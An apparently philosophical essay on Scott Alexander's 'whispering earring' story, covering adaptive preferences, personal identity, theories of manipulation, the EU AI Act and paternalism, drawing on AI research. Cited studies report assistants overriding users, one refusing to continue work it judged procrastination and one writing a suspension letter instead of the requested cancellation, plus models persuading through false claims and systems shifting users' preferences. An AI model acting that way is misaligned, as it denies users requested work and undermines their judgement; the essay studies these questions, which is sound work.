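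Elster's fox is only a rough guide to the earring's wearers, who mostly have more options than they started with but have lost an ability. A wearer would resemble the fox if she found she could no longer plan a day and decided that planning had always been tedious. Nussbaum's view applies more directly, since a late-stage wearer lacks practical reason however satisfied she is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that act for people. Such a system may pursue a person's stated objective while making her less and less able to revise it, and satisfying a preference it has induced in her is not the same as helping her flourish.

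Many people find this way of discounting someone's contentment insulting. Uma Narayan (2002) described women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veiled themselves and lived largely in seclusion. They complained freely about the discomfort and the limits on their movement, but they also had reasons for veiling, including their standing in the community. Outsiders might miss this and assume that the women had simply absorbed what men wanted. Similarly, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argued that when disabled people say they are happy as they are, critics can dismiss this as adaptation only if they have already decided that being disabled is bad.

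The earring's defender can say the same to its critics. If they assume that a life without self-direction must be worse, and then disbelieve everyone who has lived such a life and liked it, no testimony could change their minds.

Serene Khader looked for a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She pointed out that people whose preferences look adaptive often reason well. A woman who eats less than her husband may be protecting her place in a household she depends on. Khader thought outsiders should be suspicious of a person's preference only if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in bad conditions, and she would probably give it up in better ones. Even then, they should discuss it with her rather than simply override her.

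This seems a good way to treat an early-stage wearer. Her friends can ask her to leave the earring at home for a month, see whether her mind changes, and take her word for it if it doesn't. In the late stage, though, they can no longer find out what she thinks by asking, because the earring produces her answers. A contented deaf man can compare his life with his hearing friends' lives, complain about what he dislikes and change his mind about all of it, so Barnes has good reason to insist that people believe him. We can doubt the late-stage wearer's word without assuming anything about whether a life like hers could be good, because the earring we are judging also controls what she says.

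### Being glad afterwards

Even if a wearer's mind is in excellent order and she sincerely says she is glad she kept the earring on, it doesn't follow that she was right to keep it on. Elizabeth Harman's 2009 article "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" examines this kind of inference. The reasoning is often sound. For example, someone who doesn't feel like swimming may go because she remembers that she is always glad afterwards.

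Harman thought it fails in other cases, such as one she took from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A teenage girl is considering whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older, when she could give a child a better start. If she has the baby now, she will love him and be glad she had him. Her gladness will be reasonable, but she still should have waited. She will be glad because she is attached to this particular boy, who wouldn't have existed if she had waited, so her gladness isn't evidence that she made the better choice.

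After twenty years, the wearer is in much the same position. She may love a husband she met because the earring sent her to a certain dinner, and children she would not otherwise have had. If she had taken the earring off, she might now be just as glad of a different family. Harman's argument doesn't depend on damage to the wearer's brain, so it applies in the early stage too. On that argument, her gladness is some evidence that her life is good, but very little evidence that it is better than the one she gave up.

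A simpler problem with people's reactions to existing AI systems is that they often come too soon to be a reliable guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent what they were given. In separate data on user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

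Some users who sent messages Claude wrote came back to say they regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations (about one in 5,500). They think this is probably a minimum, because people with regrets may not return to say so and others may never realise anything went wrong. They found no user whose value judgements had clearly shifted in this way. Such shifts may be very rare, but people whose values have shifted may also have little reason to complain. The researchers acknowledge that the high approval ratings may also show that many people sincerely like to defer.

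*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI that adapted its advice to participants' circumstances changed their decisions without detectably changing how they rated it. Lower ratings might have shown that participants noticed the AI's influence and objected to it. Asking them whether they were satisfied would have missed that influence.

### Whose preferences should count?

If a tool can change its user's preferences, someone has to decide which preferences to judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates this question mathematically. AI researchers usually represent what a person wants by a fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do. The paper lets this function change over time, partly in response to what the system does.

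In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a believer. He now rates each round of this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he will rate each round at +100. Suppose the system does this for three rounds, and that doing nothing would be worth zero.

| Whose judgement counts | Value of three rounds |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
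| Bob as he is when each round begins | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A system that aims to please Bob as he is at the end will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist, and he will thank it. Carroll and colleagues say that this standard gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. The earring's defender uses the same standard when he points out that the wearers have no regrets.

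Judging by the preferences a person started with can go wrong too. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man named Derek wants more than anything to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that counted only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or rules out almost everything. The most cautious standard allows a system to act only if every version of the person who could result would rate the action at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. It would also rule out the earring if a woman who has just heard its first whisper would rather not become its long-term wearer.

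They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that looks welcome. A boy who hates his piano lessons and grows up to love them fits Bob's numbers exactly, and his later approval may be a good reason for the lessons. So the mathematics can't distinguish education from indoctrination. The difference depends on how the change came about and whether he could still decide to give up the piano.

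Later work has addressed this problem but not settled it. Schiller and colleagues ask whether an assistant should preserve its user's preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a model in which the more strongly AI systems hold to people's past preferences, the worse off people are, because such systems may prevent the experiences through which people grow.

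Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and propose five limits on how they may do it. One is that the person must still endorse what happened when she looks back at the end. Since a system could produce that endorsement itself, a separate limit restricts how far it may move her preferences at all. At each time t, they measure the gap Δ(t) between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have had under some baseline, such as living without it. No single gap may exceed a fixed maximum, and all the gaps together must stay within a budget B:

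Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose a wearer is asked every month how important it is to her to plan her own life, on a scale from 0 to 10. With the earring, her answer falls 0.1 further each month below what it would otherwise have been. The largest gap allowed in any month is 2, and the budget for the sum of the gaps is 5. The gaps add up to 4.5 after nine months and exceed the budget in the tenth, when they reach 5.5. By then her answer is only one point lower than it would have been, and she may not have noticed any change. A budget like this could catch a slow drift that she would never have complained about.

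Kanwal and Tran don't specify the budget or the baseline, and say that choosing them involves value judgements. Their limit would also miss a wearer who values planning as much as ever but can no longer do it. Their proposal that a system should favour keeping a person able to shape her own future when it is uncertain what she wants comes closer to protecting her. But the earring has no such uncertainty, so this protection would be weakest for the most reliable tool.

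### Has she moved into the earring?

The essayist's bolder defence is that the wearer still has her higher faculties, but they are now in the earring. If her neocortex has wasted away and she still lives a coherent life, he argues, the earring must be storing her memories and doing her thinking. He compares the earring to a computer program that imitates an abacus and gives the same result for every sum. He thinks it would be absurd to say the program only pretends to calculate. Similarly, he argues that anything that reproduces a person's behaviour, memories and values must contain a very detailed model of her, and he would regard such a model of himself as himself in most of the ways he cares about.

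He draws support from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people feel the traveller has died. Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. The replica has this continuity with the traveller, so Parfit thought being replaced by it would be about as good as ordinary survival. If Parfit was right, it shouldn't matter whether a brain or an earring carries the wearer's psychology forward.

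Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) describes a device built for this purpose. Everyone grows up with a small jewel in their skull that receives the same sensations as the brain. A mechanism called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. In adulthood, people have their brains removed and let the jewel take over. The narrator dreads this. Then his thoughts stop controlling his body, and he realises that he is the jewel and that his teacher has failed. The essayist points out that the narrator's case is a malfunction, and that for most people in the story the switch apparently goes well.

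There is a much better case that a person survives in Egan's jewel than in the earring. If a man is about to make a foolish investment and his jewel would turn it down, the jewel has made an error, and the teacher will correct it. The earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, so it differs from her wherever she would have gone wrong. As one reader of the essay objected, something that achieves her goals better than she does isn't a copy of her.

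The essayist answers that a more competent version of a person is still that person. This is true of ordinary improvement, and Parfit's theory allows people to change. But when a woman becomes wiser about money, her new judgement usually grows out of her old one, often through mistakes she remembers making. The earring's advice did not grow out of its user's judgement, since it was excellent before the earring had any information about her.

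Alexander also never says that the wearer keeps her personality. He says that she is successful and loved, and the essayist infers that her personality continues because the earring has no goals other than hers. But an earring that aims at her happiness has no reason to preserve her sarcasm or stubbornness if she would be happier without them.

Another objection is that a model of a person need not be a living person. One reader observed that a scientist who can predict everything an ant does doesn't have an ant living inside him. The abacus comparison works only if the earring runs the wearer's mind, rather than just knowing what she would say, as a wife may know what her husband will order. Alexander doesn't settle whether it does, but the wearers' deaths count against the essayist. Egan's jewel makes people immortal, as one of Alexander's first readers mentioned, whereas the earring's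 wearers die, the priests bury them, and nobody in the city treats the earring as a survivor. If the earring did carry their minds, some of them may still be in it, in the treasure vault.

Parfit's theory also creates a difficulty for the defence. Besides continuity, he discussed connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. These links usually weaken over the years, and Parfit thought that when they are weak, seriously harming one's later self is rather like harming another person. If few such links remain between the woman who heard the whisper and the long-term wearer, that woman was choosing largely for somebody else. The later wearer's contentment would then be a little like a stranger's approval of the choice. The essayist can avoid this by holding that wearers change very little, but he would need evidence for that other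 than their success.

### Would surviving be enough?

Even if the essayist is right that the wearer survives, the wearer may still have lost autonomy, as people often do without becoming someone else. A man who joins a cult and lets its leader decide whom he marries is still the same man, with the same memories and sense of humour. The chess champion who copies an engine's moves also remains the same person, though he wins more games while choosing fewer of his moves himself.

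Whether she governs herself depends on what the earring took over. It may have stored everything it needs to know about her but still make decisions with its own intelligence. This fits the story best, because the earring's advice was already better than her own ideas when her brain was healthy, and it can talk with a stranger in its own language. In that case, she might survive by Parfit's standard and still not decide how she lives.

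*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability both to set attainable goals and to achieve them reliably. A late-stage wearer achieves her goals more reliably than almost anyone, but if the earring works out what she should want next, she has lost the ability to set them.

The alternative is that her deliberation continues inside the earring. She would still weigh her options by her own values, have second thoughts, and occasionally choose something that made her less happy because she thought it mattered more. The clicks would carry out her intentions, much as nerves do, and her autonomy could survive the loss of her neocortex. The essayist's case is strongest here, but it requires more than the survival of her memories and manner. This possibility also fits badly with an earring that always recommends what will make her happiest,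 since a woman who was still deciding for herself would sometimes overrule it.

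## Where does help end and manipulation begin?

The earring doesn't lie to its wearer or threaten her, but it doesn't give her reasons either. If we describe manipulation roughly as influence that works by neither reasons nor force, "Better for you if you have bread" sounds like manipulation.

That description is too broad, though. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview hopes to impress people, but they can learn very little from one suit about what he is usually like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that it would be odd to call this manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several narrower accounts, and the earring is a hard case for some of them.

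### Influence the user doesn't notice

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, which typically works by exploiting a weakness. Its clearest example comes from an internal Facebook document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017. The newspaper reported that the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt stressed or useless. Facebook denied offering such targeting. A girl who saw a make-up advertisement at such a moment wouldn't know why it had appeared then.

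On this account, influence can be manipulative even when it is well-intentioned. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who plans an evening of drinking, though she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides to stay sober. They have manipulated her because she didn't know about their plan, even though she did what she thought best. Friends who openly tempted her with martinis wouldn't be manipulating her, because she could take their motives into account.

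By this test, the earring doesn't manipulate its wearer while it speaks in sentences, because she knows what is advising her and can weigh the advice. That would be true even if it weren't loyal to her. A critic could answer that its most important influence is hidden, since she doesn't know what it is doing to her brain. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it keeps someone unaware by undermining an assumption people can usually rely on, and most people assume that advice won't damage their brains. But they also require that somebody intends to hide the influence, and Scott Alexander never says why the earring doesn't mention the damage.

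Many philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. Anne Barnhill describes a woman, Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see what he is doing. Most people would probably still call his guilt trip manipulative, though Susser and colleagues would say that she merely acted on bad reasons or, if she couldn't resist, that he coerced her.

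### Beliefs and feelings that go wrong

In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. On his view, beliefs should be true, people should want what they have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. In Shakespeare's play, Iago gives Othello the false belief that his wife has betrayed him, and with it an unjustified jealousy. Noggle's more recent theory (2025) also covers pressure such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

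The earring does very well on Noggle's test. Its advice is true, and it doesn't nag, since it never repeats its first suggestion. Its most worrying resemblance is to gaslighting, in which a manipulator makes someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. A husband might hide his wife's keys and tell her that she is becoming forgetful. The earring's wearer also comes to doubt her judgement, but she is right to, because the earring's is better. On Noggle's account, the earring would be manipulating her only if it tried to make her doubt herself more than she should.

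Massimo Renzo (2025) offers a reply to the claim that a tool can't manipulate someone if it serves only her goals. He thinks that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. A manipulator who does this to help her reach her own goal still imposes an end on her, namely that she reach it. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her fears to stop her. On Renzo's view, the friend manipulates her even though she wants to stay away. But Renzo also thinks a manipulator must intend to make her respond badly to her reasons, and the earring seems to have no such intention.

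### Conclusions without explanations

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk says that someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he calls it indifference, because people had taken "careless" to mean lazy. One of his examples is YouTube's system for choosing the next video, which selects whatever serves its goal, regardless of whether this shows the viewer a reason to watch.

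This account counts most strongly against the earring. Klenk's test is whether the manipulator cares about showing the person good reasons, not whether she has them. He thinks parents manipulate their children when they want what is best for them but use whatever method works to get them to do it. Similarly, the earring may have an excellent reason for recommending bread, but it gives every recommendation in the same form, and the wearer learns only the conclusion.

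The defender can answer that "better for you" is a reason, at least when it comes from an adviser that is always right. If a lifeguard shouts "Get out of the water!", a swimmer has a very good reason to get out before she hears about the shark. But Klenk suggests comparing the method someone uses with the one he would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. The lifeguard is in a hurry, and would mention the shark if he had time. The earring has decades to explain its advice and, as far as Alexander tells us, never does. So Klenk's account probably implies that the earring manipulates its wearer, even in the early stage. The verdict would be less clear if the earring answered whenever she asked why, as it may have done for the sage.

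By the same reasoning, a navigation device might be manipulating a driver every time it tells him to turn left. Klenk acknowledges that he needs to avoid counting too many AI systems as manipulative. He doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, as with young children. Someone who accepts his account can therefore agree that the earring manipulates its wearer and still ask what harm this does. One likely harm is that she doesn't learn why the advice was right, so she is no better at making the next decision herself.

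### Manipulating someone with the truth

Giving people good reasons can still be manipulative. Moti Gorin describes a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. If lies or flattery worked better, she would use those. Gorin thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On his view, the politician manipulates her voters because she chooses what to say by what will win votes, even though they may end up with true beliefs and good grounds for them.

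The earring is almost her opposite. It gives no arguments, but its advice closely follows the wearer's reasons, at least where the wearer's happiness is concerned. If bread began to make the wearer ill, the earring would stop recommending it. On Gorin's account, the earring isn't manipulative, but a device built to keep the wearer listening could be, even if it explained everything well.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses a more ordinary way of manipulating people with the truth. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her view about abortion, which she believes and can defend. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would mistakenly take them as evidence against her view. Bob has no compelling reason to expect this. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it wrongs Bob, because he would want to judge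 for himself whether the facts matter. It would be different if Anna were a lawyer addressing a jury, since jurors know that lawyers may leave things out.

The earring also leaves out a fact that its wearer would consider relevant, the damage to her brain. But when it advises her to take it off, the damage would support that advice, so it isn't suppressing evidence against its own conclusion. The comparison with Anna works better for its later advice. If it recommended that she let it handle her correspondence, and kept quiet about the damage because it thinks the news would wrongly put her off, it would be doing to her what Anna does to Bob. Breakey's test is whether the method would still work if the other person knew about it, and the earring's silence would fail that test with some wearers.

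Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas argue in "Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online" (2024) that online persuasion can wrong people even when it is rational. For example, a bank might read a woman's private messages to find out which sound argument would make her switch accounts. Even though the argument is sound, she would have a complaint about how the bank chose it. (Some philosophers think that arguing with a person can also insult her judgement, but that is a complaint about paternalism.) The earring knows its wearer as intimately as anyone could, but unlike the woman in the bank example, she chose to put it on.

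### When she no longer hears the clicks

The earring is much harder to defend once it replaces sentences with clicks. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulation can be defined exactly. He thinks people recognise it by its resemblance to operating a machine, and lists features that strengthen the resemblance, such as getting into someone's head and having effects she doesn't want. With most manipulators the resemblance is metaphorical, but the earring's clicks operate the wearer's biceps much as a pilot operates a plane. Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree, and on his view the earring's late stage must be close to the extreme.

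Klenk's account gives the same result, since a click reveals no reason. Susser and colleagues might still hesitate to call this manipulation, because the earring didn't conceal the clicks and the wearer noticed them when they began, even though she no longer notices what is moving her. On Noggle's account she may have no mistaken belief or desire, because she isn't forming many beliefs or desires of her own.

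Whether a tool can manipulate anyone also depends on whether manipulation requires a mind. Susser and colleagues think someone must intend it, so an earring without a mind couldn't manipulate its wearer unless it was carrying out its maker's plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other answers, prompted by algorithms that learn to influence people in ways their designers never planned. Sven Nyholm suggests calling such influence "manipulation-like". On Klenk's view, a website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription can be manipulative because its function is to keep customers, even if no particular designer meant to trap them. This seems sensible for dealing with companies, since a customer who can't cancel has the same problem whatever the designers intended.

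### Tests for persuasive technology

Engineers needed tests of this kind before most philosophers took an interest. In 2003 B. J. Fogg, who founded a laboratory at Stanford University to study persuasive technology, defined it as technology designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. An app that congratulates its user on walking 10,000 steps would qualify. So would the earring in its early stage, if somebody designed it to change what people do. But the definition covers only the means of persuasion, so a device can satisfy it whatever its other effects on the user.

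In "Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology" (1999), Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander held designers responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome of using their technology. They also asked designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Their golden rule was that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of.

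By these principles, a maker who knew that wearers' brains waste away would be seriously at fault, because the damage is predictable after the first few wearers and the first whisper doesn't disclose how the earring works. The golden rule is less decisive. The 2026 essayist who defends the earring might happily wear it himself, and a designer with his tastes could give it to everyone without breaking the rule. The rule therefore protects users only when the designer shares their idea of a good life.

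In "The Voluntariness of Persuasive Technology" (2012), Jilles Smids argued that people who use persuasive technology should change their behaviour voluntarily, meaning that they act intentionally and no outside influence controls them. A driver who fastens his seat belt because a light reminds him does so voluntarily, but this is much more doubtful if the car sounds an unbearable alarm until he gives in. The early wearer who eats bread on the earring's advice passes this test, and the late wearer fails it because she doesn't form the intention that moves her arm. Unlike Fogg's definition, this test can give a different result after ten years of use than it gave on the first day.

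In a 2017 article, Karen Yeung identified a form of influence between advice and direct control, which she called the "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge steers people by the way it presents their options, without forbidding any of them, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level for every customer. A hypernudge uses data about each person to design the setting in which she chooses, and keeps adjusting it as she responds. A cafeteria that used hypernudges would rearrange its shelves for each customer, based on what had tempted her before.

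One of Alexander's first readers proposed magic glasses that make salad taste wonderful and bad career moves sound annoying. They would be a perfect hypernudge. Their user chose to wear them and set their strength, so their influence isn't hidden in the way the Facebook advertisements' influence would be. But she can't easily resist them by reasoning. If the earring recommends salad, she can consider the advice and reject it, but the glasses simply make her want salad. A defender of nudges could say that options always have to look some way, so they may as well look the way that helps her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the case of a man on a crowded subway train. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

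### When the tool knows its user

All of these accounts would allow an adviser to know its user well. A doctor who remembers that her patient is terrified of needles can use this to frighten him into changing his diet, or find him a treatment that comes in tablets. An adviser that uses personal knowledge to serve the user can talk about the reasons that matter to the user and leave out the rest.

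*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. The persuasion was highly personal, but it addressed the participants' own reasons, and they could answer back.

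Knowing a user well can also lead a loyal assistant to rely more on its picture of her than on what she tells it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of how AI assistants handled their users' histories and wishes. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt after a day of trying different ideas. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts, concluded that the user was procrastinating, and refused to continue. It may have been right about the procrastination, but it still overrode the user's request.

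Yang then tested, with 360 participants, what happens when an assistant acts on such a picture. In one condition, participants asked for a letter cancelling an arrangement, and the assistant wrote one suspending it instead. Of the participants who received this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people sent anything, but the letters they did send carried out their instructions. Open resistance was more of a nuisance, but it left people better able to notice that the assistant disagreed with them.

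The opposite fault is sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now. A reader of *Contra The Usual Interpretation* thought its author had met this fault in the language models he used, which had apparently gone along with his argument without raising what the reader considered an obvious objection. The earring avoids both faults because it is never wrong about the wearer. But a wearer who changes her mind about what she wants from life needs to be able to tell it, and in the late stage she may not be able to change her mind at all.

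### Personal data or better arguments?

People often fear that AI systems will use their secrets to persuade them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) tested part of this. In the study, 900 Americans debated online for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an earlier version of the model Costello used. Half of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved toward its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and having the facts didn't make human debaters more persuasive.

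This suggests that personal data caused the increase in the odds, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Participants correctly guessed about three times in four that they were debating an AI, so its identity wasn't much of a secret. But they wouldn't have known that it was using facts about them, and Susser and colleagues would call that use hidden.

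*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to that shift. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their messages with facts and evidence.

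The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The models persuaded people through the amount of apparent evidence they gave, some of it false, rather than through good arguments. They resembled Gorin's politician because their training rewarded arguments for changing minds and not for being sound. A participant who carefully weighed each claim would have been using her reason, but she could still have been misled.

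The two studies may not conflict. Salvi's participants debated in a fixed format, while Hackenburg's had freer conversations, and Hackenburg's larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of a small effect. Knowing someone's age may also help very little in an argument about taxes, but knowing her circumstances could help a great deal in advising her whether to change jobs. In an experiment mentioned earlier, an AI that adapted its advice to participants' circumstances did change what they decided.

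More recent results concern actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. None of these experiments involved an adviser like the earring, which has no position to promote and is never wrong. They also measured the effects of short conversations, so they can't show how years of relying on excellent advice would affect someone's judgement.

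### What European law forbids

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has banned some AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims at, or results in, materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must thereby cause someone to take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or others.

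If a company sold an AI version of the earring in Paris, it would probably be legal under this article in the early stage. Its advice is audible and true, and although it changes the wearer's decisions, it doesn't impair her ability to decide for herself while she still weighs what she hears. Klenk might call the advice manipulative, but the company could reply that it isn't *purposefully* so.

The clicks would be much harder to defend. The wearer no longer notices them, and the Act's explanatory recitals also cover techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. By then she can hardly make an informed decision, and the clicks certainly make her do things she otherwise wouldn't.

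The company's lawyers would focus on harm. They could show that the wearer's decisions had made her rich, and argue that the damage to her brain came from years of use rather than from any decision the clicks caused. The regulator could answer that the recitals mention harm that builds up over time, and that the loss of a neocortex is surely significant. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to hurt anyone. The company couldn't rely on the warning in the first whisper either, since the article makes no exception for systems that warn their users. The regulator seems to have the better case, though the company could dispute whether the decisions caused the harm.

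The same company could avoid the problem by removing the clicks. Its earring would then give only honest, audible advice, but some customers would still gradually stop thinking about it. Article 5(1)(a) isn't designed for that kind of loss, because it requires a forbidden technique as well as a harmful result.

### Losing autonomy without manipulation

Some philosophers question whether manipulation undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss (2005) pointed out that victims of manipulation usually still make a choice, and argued that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with the value of autonomy. Manipulation may sometimes even increase autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her ability to reflect critically on her life. The student might reasonably resent being manipulated, even though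 it made her more autonomous.

A person can also lose autonomy without being manipulated. Imagine an earring that never uses clicks and explains all its advice. It tells the wearer why bread would suit her this morning, mentions the case for eggs, and answers all her questions. Even Klenk would not call this manipulation, since the earring chooses its words to show her the reasons. She listens carefully for two months, but the explanations are always sound, so she begins to skip them. After twenty years, she can no longer plan a day or compare two jobs without help.

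A critic could say the earring should have noticed this and stopped answering. Perhaps it should have, but failing to protect someone from a bad habit isn't the same as manipulating her. A devoted daughter who takes over her father's bills and explains each one until he stops listening doesn't manipulate him either, though he may find that he can't manage his own money if she moves abroad ten years later.

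## Is it paternalistic to warn, to advise or to withhold the tool?

If a faithful adviser can damage its user's judgement without manipulating her, she may need some kind of protection. Scott Alexander's story contains two attempts at this. The earring warns each wearer to take it off, and the city eventually locks it in a vault. Wearers who keep it on also get years of advice, given for their own good. People often resent such help as paternalistic. Whether they would be right here depends partly on what paternalism is.

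### What makes an act paternalistic?

In his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only her own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Most of his examples are laws, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets. According to *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024), Dworkin later set three conditions: the paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. A tax on fried chicken can meet these conditions if a government introduces it to keep people healthy.

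Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism needn't restrict anyone's liberty. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, discusses her example of a woman who refuses to help a friend build shelves because she thinks he depends too much on other people. He is still free to build them, but she has put her judgement of what is good for him in place of his own, which Shiffrin considers paternalistic. It wouldn't have been paternalistic to explain her reasons and persuade him to try it alone, because he would have made the decision himself.

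Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), put more weight on what the paternalist thinks of the other person. On his view, a paternalist tries to benefit someone because she thinks poorly of his ability to manage the matter himself. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains that for Quong she needn't think her own ability is any better. A smoker with no willpower can act paternalistically by hiding her husband's cigarettes because she thinks he has none either.

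Cholbi builds on both views and tries to explain why some paternalistic acts are worse than others. He divides rational agency into three powers: roughly, seeing that various things are worth pursuing (recognition), choosing among them (discrimination), and acting to get what one has chosen (satisfaction). In his view, interfering with a power is worse the more central that power is to who the person is, and the more distrust the interference shows. Suppose you want a friend to be more frugal. Insisting that he not buy you birthday presents intrudes less on how he makes decisions than disabling the pop-up advertisements that tempt him to spend.

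Dworkin's definition fits the vault best, since the warning and the early advice leave the wearer free to choose. On Cholbi's account, withholding information from a person for her own benefit can also be paternalistic. So if the priests kept quiet about the wasted brains to spare the wearers distress, they acted paternalistically without restricting anyone.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, and the man is an adult in his right mind, Mill thought others should only warn him. The man may have a good reason to cross, and only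 he can judge whether crossing is worth the danger.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed this idea into soft paternalism, which protects people only from choices that aren't voluntary. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* lists what makes a choice less voluntary on Feinberg's account: coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning, or a lack of careful thought. A man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe hasn't voluntarily risked drowning, but soft paternalism lets him cross once he knows.

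Opponents of paternalism normally recommend warning people instead of forcing them. Mill even thought people could press their advice on someone who hadn't asked for it, as long as he made the final decision. The earring's first whisper seems to meet this condition, because it tells the wearer that she would do better to turn back and then lets her go on. It tells her much less than a sign reading "unsafe bridge" would, which is a serious problem for her consent. But a vague warning is paternalistic only if the earring leaves out the details for her own good.

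### Can a warning be an insult?

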